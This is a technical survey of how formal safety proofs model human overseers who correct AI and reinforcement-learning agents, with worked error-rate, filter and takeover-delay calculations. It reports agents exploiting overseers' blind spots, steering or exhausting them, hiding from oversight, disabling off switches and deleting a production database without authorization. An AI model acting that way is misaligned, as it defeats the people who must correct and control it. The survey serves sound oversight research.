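# Modeling Fallible Human Correctors in Formal Safety Proofs for AI Systems

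## What a safety proof assumes when a person can intervene

A formal safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system, as described by some model, will never do certain things, or will do them only with a small probability. Many of these proofs include a person who can intervene, such as an operator who can halt a robot, a driver who can take the wheel, or a reviewer who approves or rejects a software agent's proposed actions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now regard this oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it fails easily. Overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes add errors of their own.

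When a person or team can approve, replace or stop an AI system's next action, a safety proof has to represent them mathematically. We call this representation the corrector. Often it is a function that takes any unsafe action and returns a safe one. The proof may then be flawless and still tell us little about a real control room, because its relevance depends on how closely the people there behave like the function.

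### The intervention loop

Suppose a software agent manages a company's database. The agent proposes a command, and an engineer can either let it run or send a different one. The command that runs changes the database, and the agent reads the new state before proposing its next command. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) cites a real case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database without authorization during a code freeze.

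*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this loop for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the human observes the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic in that state, the human replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward.

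The environment in this scheme is a Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions made in sequence. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the usual definition. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything about the past that matters has to be part of the state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

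The proof also needs a safe set, meaning the states or actions that it counts as acceptable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) starts from the set of states in which every safety requirement holds. It defines an action as provably safe if every state the action could lead to is in that set and offers at least one provably safe action. The second condition excludes actions that lead to dead ends, such as a command that leaves the database intact but in a condition where any further command will corrupt it. The guarantee follows by induction, because an agent that starts in a provably safe state and takes only provably safe actions always reaches a safe state that offers another such action, until the episode ends.

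A formal guarantee of this kind applies only where its assumptions hold. The methods of Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. Sometimes the assumption is about a person. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) guarantees that a robot is safe "as long as the human takes the appropriate backup actions", such as braking to avoid a rear-end collision. If the human does not brake, the vehicles can collide without contradicting the theorem.

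### The projection and the general corrector

The ideal corrector is a projection. Write Safe(s) for the set of safe actions in state s, and C(s, a) for the action that runs when the agent proposes a. Then C is a projection if

- C(s, a) = a whenever a is in Safe(s), and
- C(s, a) is some member of Safe(s) whenever a is not.

The corrector C is a projection, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Formally, C(s, C(s, a)) = C(s, a), because the first application produces a safe action and the second leaves safe actions unchanged. In the database example, a second engineer who checked the first one's decisions would never find anything to correct. A company that hires a second reviewer evidently expects the first to make mistakes, which this model rules out.

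Krasowski and colleagues use "action projection" more narrowly, for a method that picks the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, and "action replacement" for one that may pick any safe action. The definition above covers both. Either method requires Safe(s) to contain at least one action, because no corrector can help if every available command does harm and so does waiting.

Modeling the corrector as a projection simplifies a safety proof because every executed action is then safe, whatever the agent proposes. The proof needs no assumptions about the agent's policy, so its conclusion holds even if the agent is clumsy, badly trained or hostile. Safety then depends entirely on the person's corrections.

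A more realistic model is a probability distribution, K(b | s, a, h, m), which gives the chance that action b runs when the state is s, the agent proposes a, the history is h, and the AI system has sent the corrector messages m. Including h lets the model represent fatigue and the trust that builds up after several hundred harmless commands, while including m lets it represent the effects of explanations, reassurance and pressure. A projection is the special case in which K leaves every safe proposal unchanged and puts all its weight on safe actions when the proposal is unsafe, regardless of h and m.

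The closest published model is Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process only by adding the probability that an action executes, given the state and the agent's whole policy. Because this probability depends on the policy, the model can represent a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. The model doesn't represent history and messages separately, but a modeller could include them in the state.

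Moving from C to K generally weakens the conclusion from a guarantee that failure never happens to an upper bound on its probability. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) describes the same tradeoff in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Deterministic methods give strong guarantees under fixed assumptions, while stochastic methods give bounds that hold with high probability. Perrier thinks the stochastic methods may be more practical for systems as random as language models, and people are probably no easier to handle.

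### Four claims about the person

Assuming that a corrector always turns unsafe actions into safe ones means assuming that the person notices the unsafe proposal, acts before it takes effect, and picks a safe replacement, all without the AI system steering the outcome. These assumptions can fail separately and for different reasons.

For an overseer to notice a problem, Gaube and colleagues require that the relevant information reach the overseer, and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. The engineer may read a delete command without knowing that the table it names is the live one. Noticing is even harder during long stretches of passive watching, because people are poor at staying alert.

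Whether a person can intervene in time depends on the environment as much as on the person. Saunders and colleagues require the environment to move slowly enough for a human to intervene, and they slowed down the Atari games in their experiments for the overseer. The scheme does not cover tasks that are inherently fast.

Choosing a safe replacement can take expertise. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a last-moment adjustment would avert, so their overseers needed no skill at the games. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier and often no move at the end will save the point. An overseer who waits for the obvious danger sign would then find Safe(s) empty.

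Steering is a different problem because it concerns the person and the AI system together. Langlois and Everitt identify two routes. An agent may seek states where oversight constrains it less, for instance by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. Or it may adopt a policy whose problems the overseer fails to notice, such as one that falsely appears easy to interpret. Some evidence suggests that current models can influence people unnoticed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One counter-case is that the safety case asserts the strength of human oversight without demonstrating it, even though in Google DeepMind's own tests models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. These percentages come from a sabotage test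 and do not estimate how often a working overseer would give way, but they make it hard to assume that steering is absent.

Correctors can also err by failing to stop an unsafe action or by needlessly blocking or replacing a safe one. A projection makes neither error, but many proofs only need to rule out the first. The safety check in Krasowski and colleagues' framework may reject safe actions as long as it never passes an unsafe one. Vigilance, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) assumes of a person with a shutdown button, also permits unnecessary shutdowns. An engineer who blocks every command meets such requirements but makes the agent useless.

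Saunders and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they trained a classifier to take over from the human. They set its threshold to block too much at first and planned to loosen it until the agent could learn the game. A needless intervention is harmless only if the action substituted for the blocked one is safe. For example, an engineer who interrupts a sound repair halfway through may cause the damage she was trying to prevent.

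### What small error rates add up to

Suppose the engineer notices 95% of unsafe commands. Of those she notices, she acts in time on 90%, and of those, she picks a safe replacement for 98%. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.838, so she corrects about 84% of unsafe proposals. The rest get away in three places:

| Where the correction fails | Calculation | Share of unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|
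| She does not notice | 1 − 0.95 | 5.0% |
| She notices but acts too late | 0.95 × 0.10 | 9.5% |
| She acts in time but the replacement is unsafe | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.02 | 1.7% |
| Total | | 16.2% |

That total is her residual failure probability, the chance that an unsafe action takes effect despite the corrector. None of the three success rates looks alarming on its own. Lateness contributes more to the total than the other two failures combined. Perfect timing would raise her overall success rate to 93%, while perfect noticing would raise it only to 88%.

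The rates can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the step before. If she reacts quickly to crude errors and slowly to subtle ones, measuring her reaction time only on crude errors won't give the right rate. The assumption that the agent does not steer her keeps the three rates fixed, so it isn't a fourth factor. If the agent's reassuring explanations cut her noticing rate to 60%, she corrects only 53% of unsafe proposals, even though her training and tools haven't changed.

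A far better corrector might have a residual failure probability of 0.001 per unsafe proposal. Over 1,000 independent unsafe proposals, the chance of at least one failure would still be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. For the engineer from the table, at least one failure is already more likely than not by the fourth unsafe command. Keeping the chance of any failure over 1,000 unsafe proposals to 1% would require a residual failure probability of about one in 100,000.

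These figures count only unsafe proposals, which may be rare. If one in 10,000 of the commands an agent proposes is unsafe, it will propose about ten million commands before 1,000 of them are unsafe. But a proof that holds for any agent policy can't rely on unsafe proposals being rare, because it must also cover an agent whose every proposal is unsafe.

The calculation does not require the steps to be independent. As Li and colleagues point out, if each step is correct with probability at least p given that all earlier steps were correct, then all n steps are correct with probability at least p to the power n. This condition is still demanding, because the bound must hold at the thousandth step as well as the first. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models auditors whose accuracy depends on how well they have kept up their skills, so safety can decline even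 if the audit budget stays the same.

Knowing only the average error rate is worse, because it barely limits the chance of getting through every proposal without a failure. At a rate of 0.001 per proposal, the expected number of failures in 1,000 proposals is one, however the errors relate to each other, but the chance of no failures could be anywhere from zero to 99.9%. Even the 99.9% case is less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes an engineer with a single blind spot who, on rare occasions, fails on all 1,000 proposals.

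### Where proofs put the assumption

Some work explicitly assumes that the human is perfect. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the human is "constantly watching over the agent and blocking any catastrophic actions before they happen". Because the assumption is stated, readers can judge whether anyone could meet it.

Krasowski and colleagues build the same requirement into their notation. They define a replacement function that outputs only provably safe actions, and remark that a fallback replacement could also come from human feedback. If a person supplies the replacement, the definition implies that they never choose an unsafe action.

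*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that can ask for help, after which an oversight operator may substitute another action or shut the system down. The safety theorem assumes a non-emptiness condition, meaning that at least one pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the human, has zero probability of ever executing an unsafe action. If the agent cannot avoid a state in which its fixed underlying policy may propose something unsafe, and the overseer lets such a proposal through one time in a million, no such pair exists and the theorem does not apply.

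A few proofs give the human an error rate. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) studies a person who supervises a car learning to drive in a simulator. It bounds the probability of failure in terms of how often the person's own action is unsafe and how often the person fails to intervene when the car's action is unsafe. Both rates appear in the appendix. A reader of the main text alone could easily mistake the driver for a projection that always returns a safe action, because whatever action reaches the car is called the "safe action" there.

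Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, do something similar for a person who questions a language model about its argument. In the classical theory behind their work, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. In their version, the verifier is a person who may get a check wrong, and the guarantee depends on a given bound on how often this happens. They contrast this with proofs about debate between AI systems, which treat the person as an oracle, a black box whose judgements define the right answer and so cannot be wrong.

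## Safety filters and human takeover in control and reinforcement learning

Control engineers routinely build correctors that are projections. A safety filter, for example, is software that sits between a controller and a machine, passing safe inputs through unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. Its safety proof depends only on the software and a model of the machine, so it is a useful baseline for seeing what changes when a person does the filtering.

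### Filters and shields

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the machine's state x is inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter requires the rate of change of h to be at least −α·h(x), where α is a positive constant the engineer chooses. This means that the closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly h is allowed to shrink. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the input the controller proposed.

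Suppose a robot moves along a line toward a wall. Its distance from the wall is x, and the controller sets its velocity u directly, so x′ = u. The robot is safe as long as x ≥ 0. With h(x) = x and α = 1, the condition becomes u ≥ −x. At x = 1, the filter leaves a proposed velocity of −0.5 unchanged but replaces −3 with −1. Even if the controller keeps proposing −3 from then on, the distance is e^(−t), which approaches zero without reaching it.

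In the previous section's notation, Safe(x) contains every u ≥ −x, and the filter is a projection onto that set.

Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. A car's controller sets acceleration rather than speed, and a car that travels at 20 meters per second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If h were only the distance to an obstacle, the car could reach a point where even full braking would not satisfy the condition. Defining h as that distance minus the stopping distance avoids this problem.

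A shield does a similar job for systems that move in discrete steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the database agent, the requirement might be "never delete a table unless a backup has finished since the last write". The designer also supplies a simplified model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm then solves a game between the system and the environment to find every state from which the system can meet the requirement forever, whatever the environment does. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside this set. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe.

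Like the methods in the previous section, filters and shields need an accurate model. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, note that many such methods also make strong assumptions about the environment. For example, they may assume that if the next state is safe, safe actions will always remain available.

### Small errors and missed corrections

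Now suppose a person applies the correction at the wall by hand, with a velocity error of up to 0.2. At x = 1, the person aims for −1 but may produce −1.2. If the error always points toward the wall, the robot's velocity is −x − 0.2, so x falls toward −0.2. Starting from x = 1, the robot hits the wall after about 1.8 seconds.

Adding a margin restores the guarantee. If the person aims to keep u at or above −x + 0.2, even the worst error leaves u at or above −x, and the original proof applies. But the person then has to override some safe proposals, such as −0.9 at x = 1, and a robot that starts more than 0.2 from the wall never gets closer than that if the person makes no errors.

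This works because the error has a known maximum size. When the person misses the correction, the full −3 goes through, and a robot at x = 1 hits the wall in a third of a second. A robot at the edge of the margin, x = 0.2, hits it in less than a tenth of a second. If x = 0 were a lane marking instead of a wall, the filter would at least bring the robot back afterwards, since u ≥ −x requires a positive velocity whenever x is negative. A larger margin can cover a lapse only if we know how long the lapse can last and how fast the machine can move. Engineers allow for reaction delay in the same way, but when a person may not react at all, the natural quantity to bound is a probability.

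### A guardian with an error rate

People do the filtering where nobody can write down h. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, tried hand-written rules in a driving simulator that triggered a takeover when the car got too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. Agents trained under these rules succeeded on 57% of test drives, compared with 85% under the paper's proposed method. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of listing every dangerous situation.

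Expert Guided Policy Optimization pairs the learning agent with a guardian, which consists of an expert driving policy and a switch. The switch lets the agent's proposed action through if its likelihood under the expert policy is at least η. Otherwise, the expert acts instead.

The theorem rests on one assumption about the expert. In every state, the probability that the expert's own action leads to an unsafe state is at most ε. It follows, according to Peng and colleagues, that

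V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK′/(1 − γ)].

Here V is the expected number of failures while the guardian is on duty, weighted so that a failure at step t counts as γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a failure, and one at step 1,000 counts for almost nothing. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example, so V would be 100 if every step failed. K′ is the largest number of actions the switch would accept in any one state.

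The three terms in the bracket have different origins:

- The 1 covers the expert's own mistakes, which would be there even if the expert drove all the time.
- The 1/η covers unsafe actions that the switch accepts. The expert puts a likelihood of at least η on every accepted action and at most ε on all unsafe actions together, so the unsafe part of the accepted set has a size of at most ε/η.
- The last term covers what happens later. An accepted action may lead somewhere from which even the expert would sometimes fail, and the expert's discounted risk from any state is at most ε/(1 − γ).

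A stricter switch (higher η) shrinks the second and third terms. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K′ = 1, the bracket is 1 + 20 + 99 = 120, so V is at most 12. The bound for an expert driving alone would be 0.1.

The expert in the main experiments was another trained policy, which succeeded on 86% of test drives. When Peng and colleagues replaced it with experts that succeeded on 60% and 30%, the agent had more collisions during training. They take this as support for the theorem, and it does support the direction of the relationship, but it doesn't test the size of the bound. They also ran a preliminary trial with one human supervisor on a single map, which had about six collisions in 15,000 steps.

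A human supervisor doesn't fit the theorem well. The switch requires the expert's exact likelihood of taking each action the agent might propose, which no driver can report. The theorem also derives the guardian's ability to spot danger from the expert's ability to drive, but an excellent driver can still miss danger by not paying attention.

### Wrong takeovers and missed ones

In the successor method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (2022), a person decides when to take over. For the two error rates mentioned in the previous section, Li and colleagues write ε (the human's own action is unsafe) and κ (the human misses an unsafe action by the agent). Each is the largest such chance in any state. The theorem as printed is

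V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)],

where K′ now measures how wide a range of actions the human tolerates.

The squared ε looks like a slip, because the preceding line of the proof supports only ε. With γ = 0.99, K′ = 1 and both error rates at 0.001, the printed formula gives 0.21, while the version the proof supports gives 10.1.

A shorter argument shows that the last term is unnecessary. At each step, an unsafe action by the agent gets past the human with probability at most κ, and a takeover by the human goes wrong with probability at most ε, so the step fails with probability at most ε + κ, whatever happened earlier. Summing the discounted probabilities gives V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in the example. The printed formula is therefore true, though not for the reason given in its proof. The last term in the 2021 theorem is unnecessary for the same reason, and dropping it cuts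 the bound in that example from 12 to 2.1.

These discounted figures seem reassuring mainly because they give almost no weight to failures after the first few hundred steps. A fleet operator cares about a crash in the second hour as much as one in the first minute. Suppose each of the two errors has probability 0.001 per step, which is a very poor rate for a driver. Adding the probabilities (a union bound) without discounting allows up to 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 expected failures over 10,000 steps. The training runs of Li and colleagues covered 30,000 steps in about 50 minutes, so 10,000 steps is roughly 17 minutes of driving.

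It is also close to what they observed. With a person on guard, the car had about 30 safety violations in those 30,000 steps, or one per thousand, and the person was in control 28% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the total as two orders of magnitude better than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose most competitive version had about 2,770 violations. But that version trained for a million steps, so its rate was 2.8 per thousand. Most of the improvement came from needing far fewer steps, and only a factor of about three came from fewer violations per step. Comparing the rates slightly understates the human's contribution, because the longer run includes a long stretch in which the agent could already drive. Still, the figures give little reason to model the driver as a projection.

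### A backup that need not be safe everywhere

Both driving theorems assume that the expert is reliable in every state. Wagener and colleagues need a weaker assumption. Their method uses a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and an estimate R(s, a) of the risk of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup acts from then on. R(s, backup) is the same estimate when the backup also chooses the current action. The method intervenes when R(s, a) exceeds R(s, backup) by more than a threshold θ.

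Unsafe states are final in this model, so there is at most one failure, and the bound applies to its discounted probability:

risk ≤ R(start, backup) + min(σ + θ, 2γ)/(1 − γ).

The first term is the estimated risk of letting the backup run from the beginning. The threshold θ is the extra risk the method tolerates at each step, and σ is how over-optimistic the estimate can be from one step to the next. If both are zero, the supervised agent's risk is no higher than the estimated risk of the backup alone. The cap of 2γ makes no practical difference when γ is close to 1.

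Suppose the backup's estimated risk from the start is 1% and γ is 0.99, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies each per-step allowance by 100. If θ and σ are both 0.0001, the bound is 3%. If both are 0.001, it is 21%. Once both reach 0.005, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

The backup only has to be safe from the starting state. It can be useless elsewhere and doesn't need to be good at the task. If the agent reaches a state from which the backup would crash anyway, no action looks much worse than the backup's, so the method stops intervening and lets the agent act. A rule based on the absolute level of risk would keep handing control to a backup that couldn't help. The requirement suits human backups fairly well, since a driver who can reliably take over on an ordinary road, but not in the middle of a skid, could still meet it.

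The risk estimate now has to be reliable everywhere. In every safe state and for every action, R(s, a) + σ must be at least γ times the average risk in the next state, with an unsafe state counting as a risk of 1. For a human backup, this requires a good estimate of how likely the person is to fail from each state the agent might reach. An engineer can estimate this for a braking routine by simulating it, but would have to measure how often a person fails.

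Wagener and colleagues also prove that an agent trained this way remains safe after the supervision ends if it has learned to avoid interventions almost perfectly. The proof requires that, in every state where an action would trigger an intervention, the agent has another action that wouldn't. If the backup can do things that the agent can't, such as pressing an external kill switch, this must be assumed separately. One of their experiments, with a simulated running robot, suggests that the condition matters. A simple rule based on the height of part of the robot's body prevented every violation in training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. They think this was probably because the rule left some states with no acceptable action.

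### What an agent learns from interventions

An agent that rarely proposes unsafe actions depends less on its corrector. Both driving methods therefore penalize the agent for causing takeovers, and takeovers became less frequent over time in both. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) ask when this kind of training leads to good behavior.

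Their theory assumes an ideal expert, who knows the best policy and can press an emergency stop. The chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action, so the theory leaves out fatigue, distraction and slow reactions. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the policies that cause the fewest interventions form one of its faces. That face is a single point if the expert stops every departure from the best policy, and avoiding interventions is then the same as doing the task well. But if the expert stops only one particular mistake, the face is very large, and most of the policies on it may be useless.

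In a simulated lunar lander task, the supervisor stops the agent when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, an earlier method that learns only from interventions, avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues trained an agent that landed, using their method, RIFT, which also penalizes the agent for departing from a prior policy, such as one learned by imitating demonstrations.

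They then broke the assumptions of the theory on purpose. These experiments involved no human subjects. A trained policy played the expert, and the researchers added delays and random mistakes to its stops. The table shows how often the lander succeeded after training:

| Fault in the simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Every stop comes 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
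| 99% of warranted stops never come | 20% | 95% |
| 90% chance of a needless stop in an otherwise clean episode | 67% | 91% |
| 99% chance of a needless stop in an otherwise clean episode | 59% | 61% |

RIFT tolerates missed stops remarkably well, but it measures the agent's success after training, when the supervisor is gone. A supervisor who misses 99% of dangerous moments eventually gives the agent enough information to learn from, but doesn't prevent harm in the moments they miss. Such a supervisor therefore adds almost nothing to a safety proof that covers the training period.

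The simulated lapses were also random, so a supervisor who missed a mistake once would probably stop it later. Consistent blind spots did more damage. When the supervisor's rule covered only the lander's horizontal motion, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which that rule never flagged.

### Blind spots that a learner can find

The best-documented case of an agent finding a blind spot comes from the 2017 Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues. Two members of the team oversaw agents frame by frame in three games for about four and a half hours. A classifier called the Blocker then took over and guarded the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

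In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong Blocker even worked on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A learned corrector can closely approximate a projection when the danger is simple enough.

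The Pong agent never stopped needing a guard. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in one test situation kept varying between about one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. The agent attempted catastrophic actions less often only when they switched off learning.

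Preventing catastrophes was harder in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay part of that level, where it earned more points than on the next. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die, by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

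The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of human decisions used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. A few human errors had made the death rate 20 times higher, because the agent's training rewarded it for finding situations where the Blocker failed.

The theorems about human takeover are vulnerable to the same problem, because they require ε and κ to hold in every state, including states nobody has seen yet. Suppose a driver lets an unsafe action through on 0.1% of steps in ordinary traffic and on 50% of steps in one odd situation. If the odd situation makes up one step in 10,000 during testing, the measured rate is 0.105%, which looks fine. If the agent then learns to spend a tenth of its time there, the rate rises to about 5%, even though the driver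 hasn't changed. The theorem remains correct, but it required a κ of 50% from the start, because κ has to cover the odd situation too.

Li and colleagues describe κ as a probability, but for continuous actions, such as steering angles, their formula measures the width of the range of unsafe actions that the human would let through. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, and in some state the driver overlooks a band of unsafe angles 0.001 wide. An agent that steers uniformly at random hits the band once in 2,000 tries on average, while one that has settled on an angle inside the band hits it every time. The proof does not distinguish between these agents because it assumes that the agent's probability density never exceeds 1, an assumption that a precise policy can easily violate. The proof by Peng and colleagues contains the same step. Defining κ as a probability under the agent's actual policy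 fixes the mathematics, but κ then changes whenever the policy does.

We could instead require only that the error rates hold on average over the states that the agent and human reach together. The shorter argument above still works under this assumption, since it adds up the chance of failure at each step. However, the result no longer covers every possible agent, and we would have to measure the average again as the agent learns.

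The agent can also tire the human. When the researchers removed the penalty for takeovers, the agents in both driving studies learned to head for the edge of the road. In the human study, this forced the person to take over constantly. Li and colleagues warn that frequent demands can exhaust the human and lead to late or incorrect responses. Their theorem doesn't account for this fatigue, because the human's behavior in it depends only on the current state and the agent's proposed action.

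Having people watch until rare states occur can take a lot of their time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time as the product of the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations per catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The ratio of total to catastrophic observations was this low only because a new agent enters the forbidden zone so often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the ratio rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms where a fall from a ledge would count as the catastrophe, they expected a person would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had even reached all the ledges.

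## Corrections that arrive late

A person can judge a situation correctly and still fail to prevent harm if the situation changes before the correction takes effect. Suppose the database agent damages a table at 9:00, and the engineer decides to restore a backup from 8:59. That is the right correction at 9:00, but if she doesn't restore the backup until 11:00, she erases two hours of customer orders.

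The engineer chose her correction for the state s that she saw, but it ran in a later state s′. A projection guarantees that C(s, a) belongs to Safe(s). With a delay, the proof must show that C(s, a) belongs to Safe(s′), which is a different set and may be empty. The engineer can still repair the table some other way at 11:00, but a driver who brakes too late has no safe action left.

### A fixed delay

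Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 30 meters before the brakes come on, so it needs 55 meters in total.

A driver with reaction time τ can prevent a collision only from states where the distance to the obstacle is at least vτ + v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. A larger τ shrinks this set. At 40 meters, a proof that assumes an instant corrector classifies the car as safe, but a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time will hit the obstacle.

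Discrete-step systems lose states in the same way. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) computes shields for a controller that sees each state only some steps after it occurs. A state that is lost with a delay of one step is also lost with a delay of two, so the algorithm starts from zero delay and discards more states as the delay grows. The controller must also remember the actions it has taken since the last state it observed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the method to controllers whose memory is shorter than the delay, which may be closer to how people work.

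If the person responds slowly, the system has to alert them early. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) design a car that mostly drives itself and alerts the driver when it may be about to fail. The designer supplies the driver's response time as a number of steps, T. An algorithm works out how the surroundings could force a failure, for example if another car cuts in. It sets aside every situation less than T steps from failure and finds the set of warning events, with the lowest total penalty, that must occur before the car can reach any of those situations. The car alerts the driver when it observes one of these events.

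The theorem guarantees that the alert comes at least T steps before any unsafe state. It requires the car to start at least T steps from any possible failure, so it may not apply if the driver reacts too slowly. It also doesn't cover how well the driver drives after taking over. Li, Sadigh and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the driver and the task. Over that range, the braking car would need 45 to 75 meters to stop.

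### A random delay

Suppose now that the reaction time varies from one occasion to the next, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.5 seconds. The chance that a reaction takes longer than t seconds is then e^(−t/1.5). A driver alerted at distance x has (x − 25)/20 seconds to start braking, so the chance of being too late is e^(−(x − 25)/30).

| Distance at the alert | Chance of braking too late |
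|---|---|
| 55 m | 37% |
| 100 m | 8.2% |
| 163 m | 1% |
| 232 m | 0.1% |
| 301 m | 0.01% |

A distance of 55 meters, which was always enough when the delay was fixed at 1.5 seconds, now fails more than a third of the time, even though the average reaction is no slower. Each tenfold reduction in risk requires another 69 meters. No finite distance brings the risk to zero, because the distribution puts no upper limit on reaction time.

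The exponential distribution is convenient but unrealistic, because it makes instant reactions the most likely and implies that everyone eventually reacts. If the driver is asleep on one occasion in 100 and never reacts, the failure rate is at least 1% at any distance.

The mean alone gives only a weak bound on slow reactions. By Markov's inequality, a reaction time with a mean of 1.5 seconds exceeds 1,500 seconds at most 0.1% of the time, and no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. Guaranteeing a 0.1% failure rate from this bound would require an alert 30 kilometers ahead. The difference between 232 meters and 30 kilometers comes entirely from the proof's assumptions about rare, very slow reactions.

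### How long drivers take

Takeover time is usually the time from a car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. One meta-analysis it covers found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The distributions typically have a long tail of slow drivers. Takeover times in records from four vehicle manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over to real cars.

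Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more warning. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, increasing the warning from 3 to 11 seconds raised the mean takeover time from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds. Drivers still had most of the extra time left, but a model with a fixed distribution of reaction times overstates how much a longer warning helps. Drivers may also mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms. The warning times recommended by the studies in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds.

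Danger can also continue after the driver first touches the brake. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the driver assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five.

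This is weaker evidence of late correction than it seems. Suppose the gap is 40 meters and is closing at 10 m/s. Slowing by 2 m/s² relative to the car ahead is enough to avoid a collision, because the gap shrinks by only 25 meters. But according to a formula Wang and Zhou derive, the time to collision starts to rise only when this relative deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is 2.5 m/s² here. The time to collision would therefore keep falling for a while even though the driver's response was adequate. The data do show that a correction takes time to work after it begins. The median time for a conflict to resolve was about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter of conflicts lasted more than five seconds. A proof that counts only the time to the driver's first input omits this delay.

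### What happens during the wait

So far the car has kept going at full speed until the driver reacted. Suppose instead it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it sends the alert. It stops by itself within 100 meters, so an alert at 100 meters or more keeps it safe however long the driver takes to react. At 55 meters the driver still has to act, but the chance of failure falls from 37% to 22%.

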